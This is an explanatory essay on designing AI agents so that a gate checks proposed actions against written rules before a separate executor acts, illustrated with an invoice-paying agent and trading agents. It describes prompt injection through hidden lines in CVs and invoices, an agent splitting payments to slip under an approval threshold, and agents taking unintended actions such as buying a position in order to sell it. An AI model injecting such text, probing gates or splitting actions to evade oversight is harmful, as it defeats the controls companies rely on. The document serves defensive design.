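# Separating decision-making from execution in AI agents with narrow mandates

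## What it means to separate deciding from executing

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to search files, fill in forms or call other software. Many agents also carry out whatever they decide. A calendar agent books the meeting, and a trading agent sends the order. Some designers separate deciding from executing. The agent may only propose an action, and a separate component, which holds the passwords or keys that the action needs, checks the proposal against written rules and then carries it out or refuses.

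Separating deciding from executing matters most where a wrong action immediately costs money, and finance is moving quickly towards agents that act. More than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agents, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Most of those deployments were limited in scope and had a human overseer. Related surveys two years earlier had found almost none.

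### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its two hundred suppliers. The agent opens each invoice that arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order in the company's records, and pays the supplier. In the simplest version, the agent holds the login to the company's bank account and calls the bank's payment service itself.

A German supplier bills 980,00 euros, with a comma where an English invoice would have a point. The agent reads this as 98,000 and pays that amount. The bank has no reason to object, since the login is valid, the account holds enough money and the supplier exists. The company discovers the error weeks later, when someone reconciles the accounts, and recovering the money then depends largely on the supplier's goodwill.

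Separating deciding from executing splits the system into three parts. The **proposer** does the reasoning. It reads invoices and suggests payments but has no means of making them. Each proposal is a short record with a supplier, an account number, an amount, an invoice number and a purchase order. The **executor** holds the bank login and makes the payments. The **gate** sits between them. It checks each proposal against the **policy**, a set of written rules, and then allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. Under this company's policy, the supplier must be on an approved list, the account number must match the one on file, and the invoice must be unpaid. The amount may exceed the purchase order by at most 2 percent. Payments above 10,000 euros are **human-gated**, meaning that they wait for a clerk's approval even if they meet all those conditions.

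The agent misreads the German invoice as before and proposes paying 98,000 euros. The gate checks the purchase order, finds 980 euros, and rejects the payment. A clerk receives the rejection and the reason for it, and corrects the figure in a minute.

The agent reads no more accurately than before, but its misreading now takes up only a minute of a clerk's time. The policy still lets small errors through. If the agent had read 980 as 990, the payment would have gone out, because the ten-euro difference is within the 2 percent tolerance. The check works only because the gate takes the order value from the company's own records. If the proposer supplied that value, one misreading could corrupt both sides of the comparison.

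An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes the same slip in a trading agent, which misreads a decimal separator and tries to buy 15,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether instead of 15.5. The order would have been worth about 40 million dollars, but the surrounding code capped orders at 50,000 dollars, so it never reached the exchange. The author, who met failures of this kind while building a system for live markets, recommends checking an agent's output the way a website checks a form filled in by a stranger.

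### An instruction in a prompt and a limit in code

A simpler option would have been to add a line to the agent's prompt, the text that sets out its task, forbidding payments above the purchase order. That would work much of the time, but the line would be only one of many influences on the language model's output, because the model also processes everything else it is given, including the invoice. The gate compares two numbers, so the wording of an invoice can't change the result.

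This difference matters most for **prompt injection**, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The post compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection because databases distinguish commands from data, and a well-written query keeps them separate. A language model has no such division, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text or training models to prioritize the developers' instructions. Blocking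 known phrases achieves little, since an attacker can always find another wording.

David C concludes that developers may never fully close this hole and should concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that constrains what the system can do. The post also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the invoice agent should only be able to request payments, because the suppliers whose invoices it reads are only allowed to ask the company for money.

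The policy is part of the agent's **mandate**, a larger grant of authority that covers its goal, permitted actions, limits, duration and how someone can revoke it. Mills describes the consumer's version as "bounded, revocable consent", which a firm must be able to verify when the agent acts, perhaps weeks after the customer gave it. In the O'Reilly article, the trading agent's mandate is written in a file that names a human owner, a starting date, two permitted instruments, four permitted kinds of action and the cap on order size. On the principle that "prompts are not permissions", the file is kept with the code that enforces it, outside the agent's reach.

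### Older versions of the idea

Banks have long divided authority over payments between people. Under dual approval, one employee, the **maker**, creates a payment and another, the **checker**, reviews and approves it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citi, defends the practice because everyone eventually makes a mistake, however clever or well trained. Regulators also worry about dishonesty. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Controls and mitigation* (2020) warns that conflicting duties without dual controls may allow staff to conceal losses and errors, and the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires a "four-eyes" principle that includes cross-checking and double signatures. None of these sources treats the second signature as sufficient, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* cautions against relying on any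 single control to prevent fraud.

A gate takes the checker's place but does not exercise judgement. It applies only the rules that someone thought to write, so it can miss an unusual invoice from a familiar supplier that an experienced clerk might notice. However, it applies those rules to the ten-thousandth payment just as it did to the first, which human approvers often fail to do.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder present eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, **least privilege**, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Reading an invoice does not require a bank login, so the part of an agent that reads invoices should not have one.

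Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of **complete mediation** is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For agents, this means that no action takes effect without passing the gate. This condition is easy to break by accident. The invoice agent can bypass the gate if it can also use a company card saved in a web browser, or email instructions to the company's contact at the bank. It can also do so if an engineer connects it directly to the bank for an afternoon while the gate is being repaired. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrusted remembered approvals, which can become outdated if, for example, a supplier that passed the check in March is off the list by June.

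A third principle of theirs, fail-safe defaults, explains why the manufacturer keeps a list of approved suppliers rather than banned ones. If a legitimate supplier is missing from the approved list, its payment is blocked and it soon complains, whereas an omission from a banned list lets a bad payment through, and quite possibly nobody notices.

The nearest ancestor of the proposer and executor is a redesign of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The part of OpenSSH that handled connections from strangers over the internet used to run with full control of the machine, so one programming error there could give an attacker the same control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described how they divided the program, a technique they called **privilege separation**. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. For operations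 that require privilege, it sends a request to a small privileged process, the monitor, which validates the request and performs the operation itself.

The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and which ones depends on how far the login has progressed. It shuts down if it receives an invalid request. It never hands over the server's secret signing key. The unprivileged process sends the monitor the data to be signed and gets back a signature, much as the invoice agent can get an invoice paid without seeing the bank login.

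After the division, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues inferred that roughly two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra power, assuming errors were spread evenly through the code. Better evidence came from five security holes in OpenSSH and its libraries, some of which were unknown when they did the work. They found that the division would have contained all five. Logging in took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before the division. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

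*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) applies the design to AI agents, citing OpenSSH as a precedent. Fokou requires that the system that reasons about actions be structurally unable to execute them, that the system that executes them be unable to reason about them, and that an independent validator stand between the two. The executor must be unable to reason so that a cleverly worded document cannot persuade it.

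The analogy with OpenSSH has limits, though. The monitor mostly checks things that have definite answers, such as whether a password is correct. A payment gate can check that an invoice matches an order, but not whether the company should have placed the order. Both designs also leave a successful attacker with some power. Someone who exploits a flaw in OpenSSH after logging in still has all the powers of an ordinary user, and someone who takes over the proposer by prompt injection can still propose any payment that the policy allows. The potential harm depends on how much the policy allows, which is one reason to keep mandates narrow.

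### Five roles for the human

Separation determines what an agent can access, but not how much a person takes part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment by remote control, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators already use.

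Feng and colleagues described how one imaginary agent would behave at each level, with the same model, tools and request throughout. They did this to show that autonomy is the designer's choice, not a by-product of capability. Mills adopted the five roles for retail finance and gave an example of each. The table adds the invoice agent.

| Human's role | Division of work | Example from Mills | The invoice agent |
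|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human directs; the agent helps on request | Summarising a product's terms | Extracts the amount when a clerk asks |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both act | Comparing savings products while the customer refines the search | Matches routine invoices while the clerk handles disputed ones |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for guidance | Building a plan to switch provider and asking for preferences | Drafts the week's payment run and asks which suppliers come first |
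| Approver | The agent acts; the human signs off key steps | Preparing a transfer for approval | Pays small invoices and submits large ones for a yes or no |
| Observer | The agent acts; the human monitors | Executing approved actions and logging them for review | Pays everything within policy; the clerk reads the log |

Here "consultant" always means the human, whom the agent consults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, also records a rival scale in which the AI is the consultant, and even the executive summary of the Mills Review slips into that usage. The difference between a consultant and an approver is small. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent with a consultant asks what the user wants from a report, while an agent with an approver picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

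A larger disagreement concerns the word "observer". For Feng and colleagues, the observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Mills has the agent act "within boundaries set in advance", which presupposes something like a gate. An agent that can pay twelve utility companies up to 200 euros each and an agent that can pay anyone any sum may both have mere observers, yet they pose very different risks. The autonomy spectrum omits this difference, which Feng and colleagues capture by distinguishing autonomy from agency, the capacity to act that an agent gets from its tools. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and the agent that pays utility companies is close to that.

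A company can change the agent's role over time. It can begin in **shadow mode**, running the agent on live invoices and recording its proposals without executing them. This is similar to **paper trading**, in which traders simulate trades at live market prices without real money. Once the agent is making payments, a **circuit breaker** can halt it or reduce its autonomy when a metric crosses a set limit, for instance when the gate rejects more than five proposals in an hour.

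### Who decides, who executes, who sets the limits

Mills observes that the regulatory significance of an agent depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself, and where human approval comes in. People tend to conflate such factors when they discuss autonomy, so it helps to ask separately who decides on an action, who executes it, and who sets the limits on it.

If a company's clerk must approve every payment but its AI agent holds the bank login, the clerk decides and the agent executes. This arrangement is less cautious than it looks, because the clerk's approval counts only if the agent stops to ask for it. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the login moves to an executor behind a gate, the request for approval no longer depends on how important the agent thinks the payment is,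 because the amount triggers it.

At another company, no clerk approves anything. The agent chooses which invoices to pay and when, the gate checks each proposal, and the executor pays. The agent has the highest level of autonomy but has never held a credential. Full separation is therefore possible when autonomy is high, and it can be entirely absent when autonomy is low.

Limits get the least attention of the three. Suppose the manufacturer lets its invoice agent add suppliers to the approved list, to save the clerks some typing. Every payment still goes through the gate, but anyone who controls the agent, or misleads it with an invoice, can now add a supplier and then propose a payment that will pass the gate's check against the list. Baker Boyer, an American bank, distinguishes two protections in its guide for business customers. Dual control requires two people for each transfer, whereas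 separation of duties keeps any one person from having access to all the critical functions. The manufacturer still has dual control, but it lost separation of duties when it let the agent change the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check O'Hara's own permission, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions on the file, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up the chain. For the invoice agent, the chain should end with someone like the finance director, who can edit the supplier list and the 10,000-euro threshold but cannot propose a payment.

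## How an execution gate works and what it can guarantee

A gate can check a proposed payment in a few milliseconds, and several designers have described the check precisely enough to prove something about it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that many recent designs aim to separate "the brain from the hands", including Parallax and CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from steering an agent's plan. The proof takes a few lines, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy because a company has to make them true by other means.

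### One payment from proposal to record

The German supplier sends its next invoice, number 2093, again for 980,00 euros, and this time the agent reads it correctly. The agent fills in a **typed proposal**, a record with fixed fields that each accept only one kind of value. The amount must be a number, for instance, and the operation must come from a short list. The gate discards any proposal with a missing field, an extra field or a sentence where a number belongs. A hidden instruction in an invoice can still affect the values the agent enters, but the gate rejects any operation that isn't on the list, such as approving a new supplier.

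Language models phrase the same request differently from one run to the next, so the gate converts the proposal to a standard form. "€980", "980.00 EUR" and "EUR 980" all become the number 980.00 with the currency code EUR, and the gate puts the fields in a fixed order. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) calls the result the **canonical action**. A hash function turns it into a short fingerprint, which is the same for every wording of the request and changes if the amount changes by a cent.

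The gate now checks the canonical action against the policy and the company's current records. Fatmi's gate can permit, deny or defer an action. The 980 euros match the order, so the gate permits the payment. It would defer a payment above 10,000 euros to the clerk. If the clerk approved, the approval would be added to the records and the gate would run the whole check again. If the supplier was no longer on the approved list by then, the gate would stop the payment despite the approval.

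The permission comes with a pass that is valid only for this fingerprint and for a limited time. The executor rejects any request without a matching pass. This request has one, so the executor logs in to the bank and pays.

For each decision, the gate also records the action's fingerprint, the policy version, a fingerprint of the facts it consulted, the verdict, the time, and the previous record's fingerprint. Anyone who later alters an entry breaks the link to the next one. The company can use these records for audits and for testing policy changes. If the finance director wants to cut the tolerance from 2 percent to 1, for example, the company can rerun last year's proposals against the stricter policy and count the refusals, without making any payments. It has to keep the facts themselves for this, because nobody can recover them from a fingerprint. The record proves only what the gate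 decided, so the company still needs the bank statement to check what the bank then did.

### A formal model

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, turn steps like these into mathematics. They have in mind agents that manage cloud servers, where a perfectly well-formed command can delete a live database, but the model fits payments too. The agent M receives a goal G and a picture ŝ of the current state of affairs. It produces a proposal i and a justification J:

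M(ŝ, G) → (i, J)

The agent is random, so the same inputs may lead to different proposals on different runs. The model assumes nothing about the agent's skill or honesty.

The gate is an evaluation function E, which takes the proposal, the true state s and the policy P, and returns 1 for "allow" or 0 for "refuse":

E(i, s, P) = Policy(i, s, P) AND Consistency(i, J, ŝ)

The policy check uses the true state to test the proposal against the written rules. The consistency check compares the agent's reasons for the proposal with the true state. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent proposes shutting down a server because of high processor load, but the measured load is 15 percent. No rule forbids the shutdown, but the reason for it is false. An invoice agent might likewise propose paying a month early to earn a discount that the supplier does not offer.

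The executor is an operator X:

X(i, s, P) = the action that i describes, if E(i, s, P) = 1

X(i, s, P) = ⊥, otherwise

The symbol ⊥ means no result, so a refused proposal changes nothing. The prototype by He and Yu also refuses a proposal whenever it cannot parse it or complete a check.

The agent gets ŝ instead of s because He and Yu want to keep a company's secrets from the outside firm that runs the language model. The agent sees a placeholder such as "Node-A7x" in place of a server's name, and the executor swaps the real name back in. ŝ must carry zero mutual information about the identities behind the placeholders, so seeing ŝ does not help anyone guess them. This works better for servers than for invoices, because an invoice agent has to read a page with the supplier's name on it.

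The consistency check in the formula uses ŝ, the agent's own picture of the situation, while the prototype uses live measurements. A check against ŝ finds faulty reasoning but passes proposals that follow sensibly from false or outdated data. Live measurements also catch some of those proposals.

### The guarantee

He and Yu make four assumptions:

1. **Deterministic evaluation:** the same proposal, state and policy always get the same verdict.
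2. **Deterministic execution:** an approved proposal always leads to the same concrete action.
3. **Closed execution:** nothing changes the outside world except through X. This is complete mediation under another name.
4. **Context completeness:** the facts available to the gate include everything needed to judge whether a proposal is correct and safe.

If all four hold, no action that breaks the policy executes. Suppose a payment goes out. Closed execution means it came from X. X returned an action rather than ⊥, so E was 1 for some proposal i, which requires the policy check to be 1. Context completeness means the check had every relevant fact, so i complies with the policy. Deterministic evaluation means chance played no part in the verdict. Deterministic execution means the payment is the one i describes, so the payment complies with the policy.

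This argument holds whether the agent is competent, confused, or controlled by an attacker, which is the main appeal of the design.

The second assumption has to mean that execution is faithful to the proposal as well as repeatable, because an executor that always pays the wrong account is still deterministic. He and Yu's own theorem is weaker on this point, stating only that every executed action had an approved proposal behind it. The theorem also states that the log is enough to reconstruct each action, and that executed actions carry no information about the hidden identities. The last claim seems too strong as written, because an executed action contains the real server or account that the placeholder stood for.

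### What fails without each assumption

Suppose a company replaces its coded rules with a second language model, which reads each proposal and refuses a certain kind of bad payment 99 times out of 100. Evaluation is no longer deterministic, and an agent that submits the same bad payment 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it through at least once, if the verdicts are independent. For this reason, *Decision Intelligence Runtime (DIR)* (Huk, 2026), a specification that grew out of an autonomous trading system, keeps language models out of the blocking path. A model may compare an agent's narrative with its proposal and flag a mismatch for later review, but by default the transaction proceeds. Huk allows a stricter setting that blocks on a mismatch, but warns that a model update could then stop transactions that used to pass.

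Execution can go wrong even after the gate has correctly approved a payment. If proposals name a supplier but give no account number, and the bank's address book has two firms called Müller, the gate may approve a payment to one and the executor may pay the other. Timeouts cause a more common failure. The executor sends a payment of 980 euros, gets no response and sends it again, so the bank pays twice although the gate approved only one payment.

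Closed execution fails whenever the agent has another route to the money, like the company card saved in a browser. He and Yu enforce it by giving the agent no credential that can change anything. In their prototype, even the executor gets a new, narrow credential for each approved action, which expires when the action is complete. Fatmi tested closed execution with 10,000 attempts to call a tool without going through the gate and 10,000 more through different client software, and none succeeded. However, Fatmi also reports coverage, the share of execution attempts in which nothing ran without a valid pass, and in normal operation it was 0.9993 instead of 1. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected on purpose. That may well be right, but in a company that pays 10,000 invoices a year, a real gap of that size would mean seven payments that the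 proof doesn't cover.

Context completeness is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose the manufacturer's French subsidiary has already paid invoice 2093 and recorded the payment in its own ledger, but the gate reads only the German ledger. The rule that an invoice must be unpaid is sound and the gate applies it correctly, but the supplier is still paid twice. Taken literally, the assumption requires every fact that bears on whether the payment is correct, and no company keeps records that complete. A company can realistically supply every fact that its policy mentions, but then the guarantee covers only compliance with that policy.

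### The prototype's results

He and Yu built a prototype called OpenKedge and tested it on their own benchmark of 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud infrastructure. Of these, 7,500 were routine and 2,500 were unsafe. The researchers generated the unsafe requests by provoking a simulated model into misbehaving. The policy check stopped 2,325 of them, or 93 percent, and the consistency check stopped the remaining 175. Only the routine requests executed, and the log was enough to reconstruct each one.

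The whole process added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, and 95 percent of requests took less than about 22 milliseconds. The policy check accounted for 6.8 milliseconds of the median and the consistency check for 2.3. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds for Faramesh on a single workstation, though with a different workload. Language models often take seconds to reason about a decision, so the added delay is a weak objection to gates except in the fastest kinds of trading. A check that consults live outside systems takes longer. O'Reilly's article on the Decision Intelligence Runtime mentions 200 milliseconds, and describes that delay as minor compared with a duplicate order for 50,000 dollars.

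The perfect score is good evidence that the software does what the formulas describe, but poor evidence of how many harmful requests a gate would stop in a real company. Every unsafe request in the benchmark either broke a written rule or came with a reason that the data contradicted, which are the two faults the gate checks for. The benchmark contained no request that was permitted and came with a true reason but would still have done harm.

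### What the gate should read

Fatmi and He and Yu disagree about the agent's justification. He and Yu check it. Fatmi throws it away before the gate does anything, along with the rest of the agent's reasoning, because it is unstable and has no authority. Only the canonical action A reaches the decision function B, and it executes under a single condition:

Exec(A) if and only if B(A, P, S) = PERMIT

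Here P is the policy and S is the system's state. A timeout, a crash or a missing policy causes the action to be refused or deferred, never executed. The canonical action has seven parts: who acts, on which system, with what operation, on what object, with what parameters, how far the effects could spread, and in what circumstances. Fatmi contrasts this with ordinary access control, which determines who may use a bank account but not whether a particular payment should be made from it.

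The standard form keeps an agent from getting around a rule by wording its request differently. Faramesh converts "prod" and "production" to the same action, so a policy that forbids releasing software to "production" also applies when an agent writes "prod". For this to work, somebody has to decide in advance which expressions mean the same thing. The conversion also cannot supply missing details, such as the figure when a proposal asks to pay "the usual amount".

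A justification check catches careless agents, whose stated reasons conflict with the data. It is much less effective against an agent controlled by an attacker, who can supply a reason that fits the data. Fatmi's gate would not detect a careless agent's false reason, but a persuasive justification cannot influence it.

### Whether to explain a refusal

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, hide the gate's reasoning from the agent. Their language model begins by planning the tool calls that a task needs, and separate software then runs them. Before each call, the gate makes three comparisons:

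t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

The tool t must be on the list S of allowed tools. Its impact I, given the parameters p, is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting, and must not exceed either of two ceilings. Whoever starts the task sets one ceiling, σ, which Guerin and Guerin call "intent", and the policy can set another, c, for each tool. Finally, an outside service C must clear the user u for the particular resource, and no response counts as a refusal. If the manufacturer ran its invoice agent overnight with σ at 0, the agent could read invoices but could not pay any, regardless of what the invoices contained.

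When the gate blocks a call, the agent receives a generic error, as if the tool had broken. Guerin and Guerin worry that an agent that knows which rule stopped it can reword its request until it passes. They cite experiments in which attackers who adapted to a defence's responses beat each of twelve defences more than 90 percent of the time.

Planning in advance gives limited protection because the model reviews the results after each batch of calls and can add new steps. In Guerin and Guerin's worked example, the first plan contained one step, and later reviews added most of the ten calls the system made. Text in a retrieved document can therefore still influence later steps, so security depends on the gate.

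The Decision Intelligence Runtime does the opposite. It returns a reason, such as "risk limit exceeded", and usually gives the agent three attempts to correct its proposal before ending the process. A second O'Reilly article argues that if the refusal and its reason are missing from the agent's next round of reasoning, the agent will make the same proposal again. But feedback can also make matters worse. *DIR-minified* (Huk, 2026), a companion to the specification, describes how the trading agent tried to sell a position it no longer held, and the broker returned an error. After three retries, the agent concluded that it should first buy the position so that it could sell it.

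Neither side has tested its case. Guerin and Guerin ran 40 queries to compare their system with a conventional agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result. On the hardest ten, their fastest mode averaged 25 seconds and completed all ten, while the conventional agent averaged 44 seconds and completed eight. The experiment included no attacks, and Guerin and Guerin state that nobody has formally verified the gate. Huk describes incidents from one trading system without saying how often they happened. The claim in *KAIJU* that hiding the reasons leaves no room for probing is too strong, because the agent still learns which calls succeed, and an attacker can vary a request and watch the outcome.

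Whether the gate should tell the invoice agent why it stopped a payment probably depends on the rule. If the agent learns that the amount does not match the purchase order, it knows to read the invoice again, and an attacker gains little because only the company's buyers can create an order. But if the agent learns that payments above 10,000 euros go to a clerk, anyone who controls it could split a bill of 30,000 euros into four invoices of 7,500 against the same order, each of which would pass. The gate could explain the mismatch to the agent and the threshold only to the clerk.

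### Stale data and duplicate orders

Huk's trading agent once took about 15 seconds to decide to buy at 100 dollars. The price was 99.50 when the agent started and 101.20 when the order went out. The agent's reasoning was correct, but its price data was out of date by then. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it breaks context completeness in a way that better records cannot fix.

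The Decision Intelligence Runtime gives the agent a **context snapshot**, a frozen copy of the relevant facts with its own fingerprint, and each proposal must cite the snapshot it was based on. Immediately before the executor contacts the broker, the runtime rereads the live facts and aborts if they have changed too much. How much change to allow is a matter of judgement. O'Reilly's sample settings allow the price to move by 2 percent and trading volume by 15 percent, allow no change in the position held, and reject any snapshot older than 30 seconds. The price in Huk's example moved by 1.7 percent, so those settings would have let the bad trade through, while the 0.5 percent limit Huk suggests would have stopped it.

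A proposal can also include conditions. For example, the agent can propose "buy at 100 dollars or less, within the next five minutes" instead of "buy now", and the runtime checks those conditions at the moment of execution. If the agent reasons slowly, it may miss some opportunities, but it won't make trades that fail its conditions. The runtime runs the same check when a person overrides a refusal, because that person's information may also be out of date.

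A small gap remains between the last reading and the broker's receipt of the order. Fatmi concedes that closing it completely would mean locking all shared data during every decision. Huk locks only scarce resources. If the manufacturer has 10,000 euros in its account and two agents each propose a payment of 6,000, each proposal passes when checked alone. The runtime reserves the money for one payment while it completes the checks, and refuses the other.

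Duplicates need a different remedy. When the network timed out, Huk's system retried its orders, bought the same position twice and later sold it twice. The runtime now gives each action an **idempotency key**, a fingerprint that marks repeated attempts as one and the same action:

Key = SHA256(decision ID + step ID + parameters)

SHA256 is a standard hash function. The decision ID identifies the line of reasoning that led to the action. If a key appears a second time, the runtime returns the stored result of the earlier attempt without calling the broker. The formula leaves out the attempt number and the context snapshot. If it included the snapshot, a retry ten seconds later would have a new price and therefore a new key, and the runtime would treat it as a new order.

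Faramesh identifies duplicates by the action's fingerprint and uses no decision ID. In Fatmi's test, 64 parallel processes submitted the same action a million times, and it never executed twice. Faramesh and the runtime's ID-based keys fail in opposite cases. If the German supplier emails invoice 2093 twice, the agent may start two decisions with different IDs. Faramesh would recognize the repeat, but the runtime's keys will not match, so only the rule against paying a paid invoice prevents the second payment. A trader who wants to buy 10 ether now and 10 more in an hour is making two separate decisions with identical contents. The runtime can distinguish them, but Faramesh would block the second purchase unless the policy allows repeats or some field differs.

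Huk's scheme can also repeat an action when an outside service's reply gets lost. In the specification's flow chart, the runtime stores a result only after the service reports success. If a bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost, the runtime has stored nothing, so the retry finds no earlier result and pays again. If the runtime instead marked the payment as done before calling the bank, a crash between the two steps would lose the payment. The company can avoid both problems by sending the key with the payment, so that the bank can recognize a repeat, or by asking the bank what happened before trying again, but both methods require the bank's cooperation.

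### Permitted and still wrong

Invoice 2093 is for twenty valves at 49 euros each. They arrived on Tuesday, and half of them leak. The purchasing manager phoned the supplier, agreed to withhold payment until replacements arrive, and recorded this only in a notebook. On Friday the agent proposes paying the 980 euros because the invoice matches the order and is due today, which is true. The supplier is on the approved list, the account number matches, the data is current, the payment is not a duplicate, and the amount is far below the clerk's threshold. The gate therefore permits the payment, and the manufacturer pays for leaking valves and loses its best means of getting them replaced.

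The company can respond with a new rule that the warehouse must accept a delivery before the gate allows payment, but rules written after an error tend to be specific to that error. This one would have caught the problem with the valves, but it would miss an order that somebody placed twice by mistake, with two order numbers, two good deliveries and two accurate invoices.

None of the designers claims that a gate ensures good decisions. Fatmi excludes the correctness of an agent's intentions from what Faramesh guarantees, and Huk distinguishes "Kernel Compliance", the technical safety of a single transaction, from "Business Health". In Huk's example, an agent allowed to give discounts of up to 15 percent gave every customer the full 15 percent. Each discount passed the check, but together they eliminated the profit. Huk lists this among the failures of a trading system, where customer discounts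 seem out of place, so it may be an illustration rather than a real incident. An invoice agent could do similar damage by paying every bill on the day it arrives, a month before it is due, and emptying the account just before payday. Jing and colleagues describe the same problem in agents' use of tools, where each call can look harmless while the full sequence is unsafe.

Huk handles such patterns by monitoring aggregate figures after the fact. For example, a monitor can track the average discount over 30 days and suspend the agent when that average crosses a limit. Only a person can reinstate the agent. This catches the discounts after some of the money has been lost, but it misses the payment for the valves because a single payment has no pattern to detect.

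The runtime also requires each proposal to include a fingerprint of the agent's mission, the written statement of what it is supposed to achieve. The gate can use this to confirm that the agent has the right mission statement on file, but not that paying for the valves serves that mission. The second O'Reilly article presents the fingerprint as protection against an injected instruction that changes the agent's objective. However, the fingerprint still matches if an instruction changes what the agent does without changing the text of the mission.

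## The case for narrow mandates and explicit goals

The manufacturer's gate let the payment for the leaking valves through because the policy allowed it, so the harm an agent can still do depends on how much its mandate permits. Advocates of narrow mandates claim that a narrow task puts fewer harmful actions within the agent's reach, allows fuller testing, puts a known limit on the worst possible loss, and makes it easier for people to notice when the agent departs from its task. The claim about the worst loss is the strongest, and the one about noticing departures is the weakest.

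### Fewer harmful actions within reach

Removing a permission from an agent can never give it new ways to do harm, but how much harm this prevents depends on the permission. Suppose the invoice agent can read invoices, search purchase orders, propose payments, email suppliers and change the account numbers on file. The agent would be nearly useless and hardly any safer if it couldn't search purchase orders. Removing its permission to change account numbers would take away the easiest way to steal, because a payment to a thief's account would no longer match the number on file.

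Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can both read the payroll and email outsiders can leak everyone's salary, but it could do little damage if it had no way to send data out or no access to confidential information. Five permissions form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so a reviewer has far more combinations to consider for a broad agent.

Narrowing an agent's mandate makes it less useful. But in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful safety guarantees while language models remain open to prompt injection. They instead describe six ways to build agents for particular jobs. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

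The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model only matches a request to one action from a fixed list and never sees the results. It could answer a supplier's enquiry by sending a payment date or forwarding the message to a clerk, but it could not read an invoice, look up the order and then decide what to do next.

A plan-then-execute agent is more flexible. It fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted. For example, it might plan to open an invoice, find the order and propose the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice cannot add a step, though it can still falsify the amount. The agent also cannot change course if the "invoice" turns out to be a credit note. Another design uses two language models. One reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The other has tools but never sees that text, and it receives the first model's answers as placeholders whose contents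 it cannot read. It can pass on an account number this way, but it cannot check whether the number looks odd.

A company can roughly estimate how much extra work a narrow mandate leaves for its staff. If the mandate covers 85 percent of 10,000 invoices a year, and a clerk spends four minutes on each of the other 1,500, that adds up to 100 hours of work a year. Some companies will find that too much and may reasonably choose a broader mandate.

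### Testing a narrow task

When the possible requests are limited and well defined, a company can check its policy against every one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, did this for agents that request data from certificates of origin, the documents that tell customs officers where goods were made. Seven requesters, eight purposes, and a fixed set of actions and data fields gave 344,512 possible requests. Their software evaluated all of them before and after each change to the rules.

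That was feasible only because the certificate had ten fields. Each extra field doubles the number of possible selections, so a document with thirty fields would have produced about 360 billion requests.

Such a test covers the policy but not the agent. The agent reads free text that nobody can list in advance, so a company has to test it on samples. If the agent reads 3,000 varied invoices without an error, the company can be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate on similar invoices is below about 0.1 percent. A general assistant with fifty tasks would need fifty such samples, and for many of those tasks people would disagree about the right answer. Mills makes the related point that firms can test small specialised models more easily against known outcomes.

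The argument applies only to invoices similar to those in the sample. It doesn't cover a new supplier's unusual layout or an invoice that an attacker has written to mislead the agent. Testing a narrow task therefore gives good evidence about routine errors but little about attacks.

### A limit on the worst loss

Suppose the manufacturer's British subsidiary runs its own invoice agent. The gate refuses any payment above £2,000 and any payment that would take the day's total above £10,000. If the staff discover a problem and stop the agent after three days, the most that can have gone astray is:

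worst loss = daily cap × days until the agent stops = £10,000 × 3 = £30,000

This formula doesn't depend on the proposer, so the limit holds whatever the agent does, even if the company switches to a different language model.

The cap of £2,000 per invoice does not appear in the formula either. It forces a thief to make at least fifteen payments, which gives the staff more chances to notice. On its own it would do little to limit the total loss, because an agent with no daily cap could make a thousand payments of £2,000.

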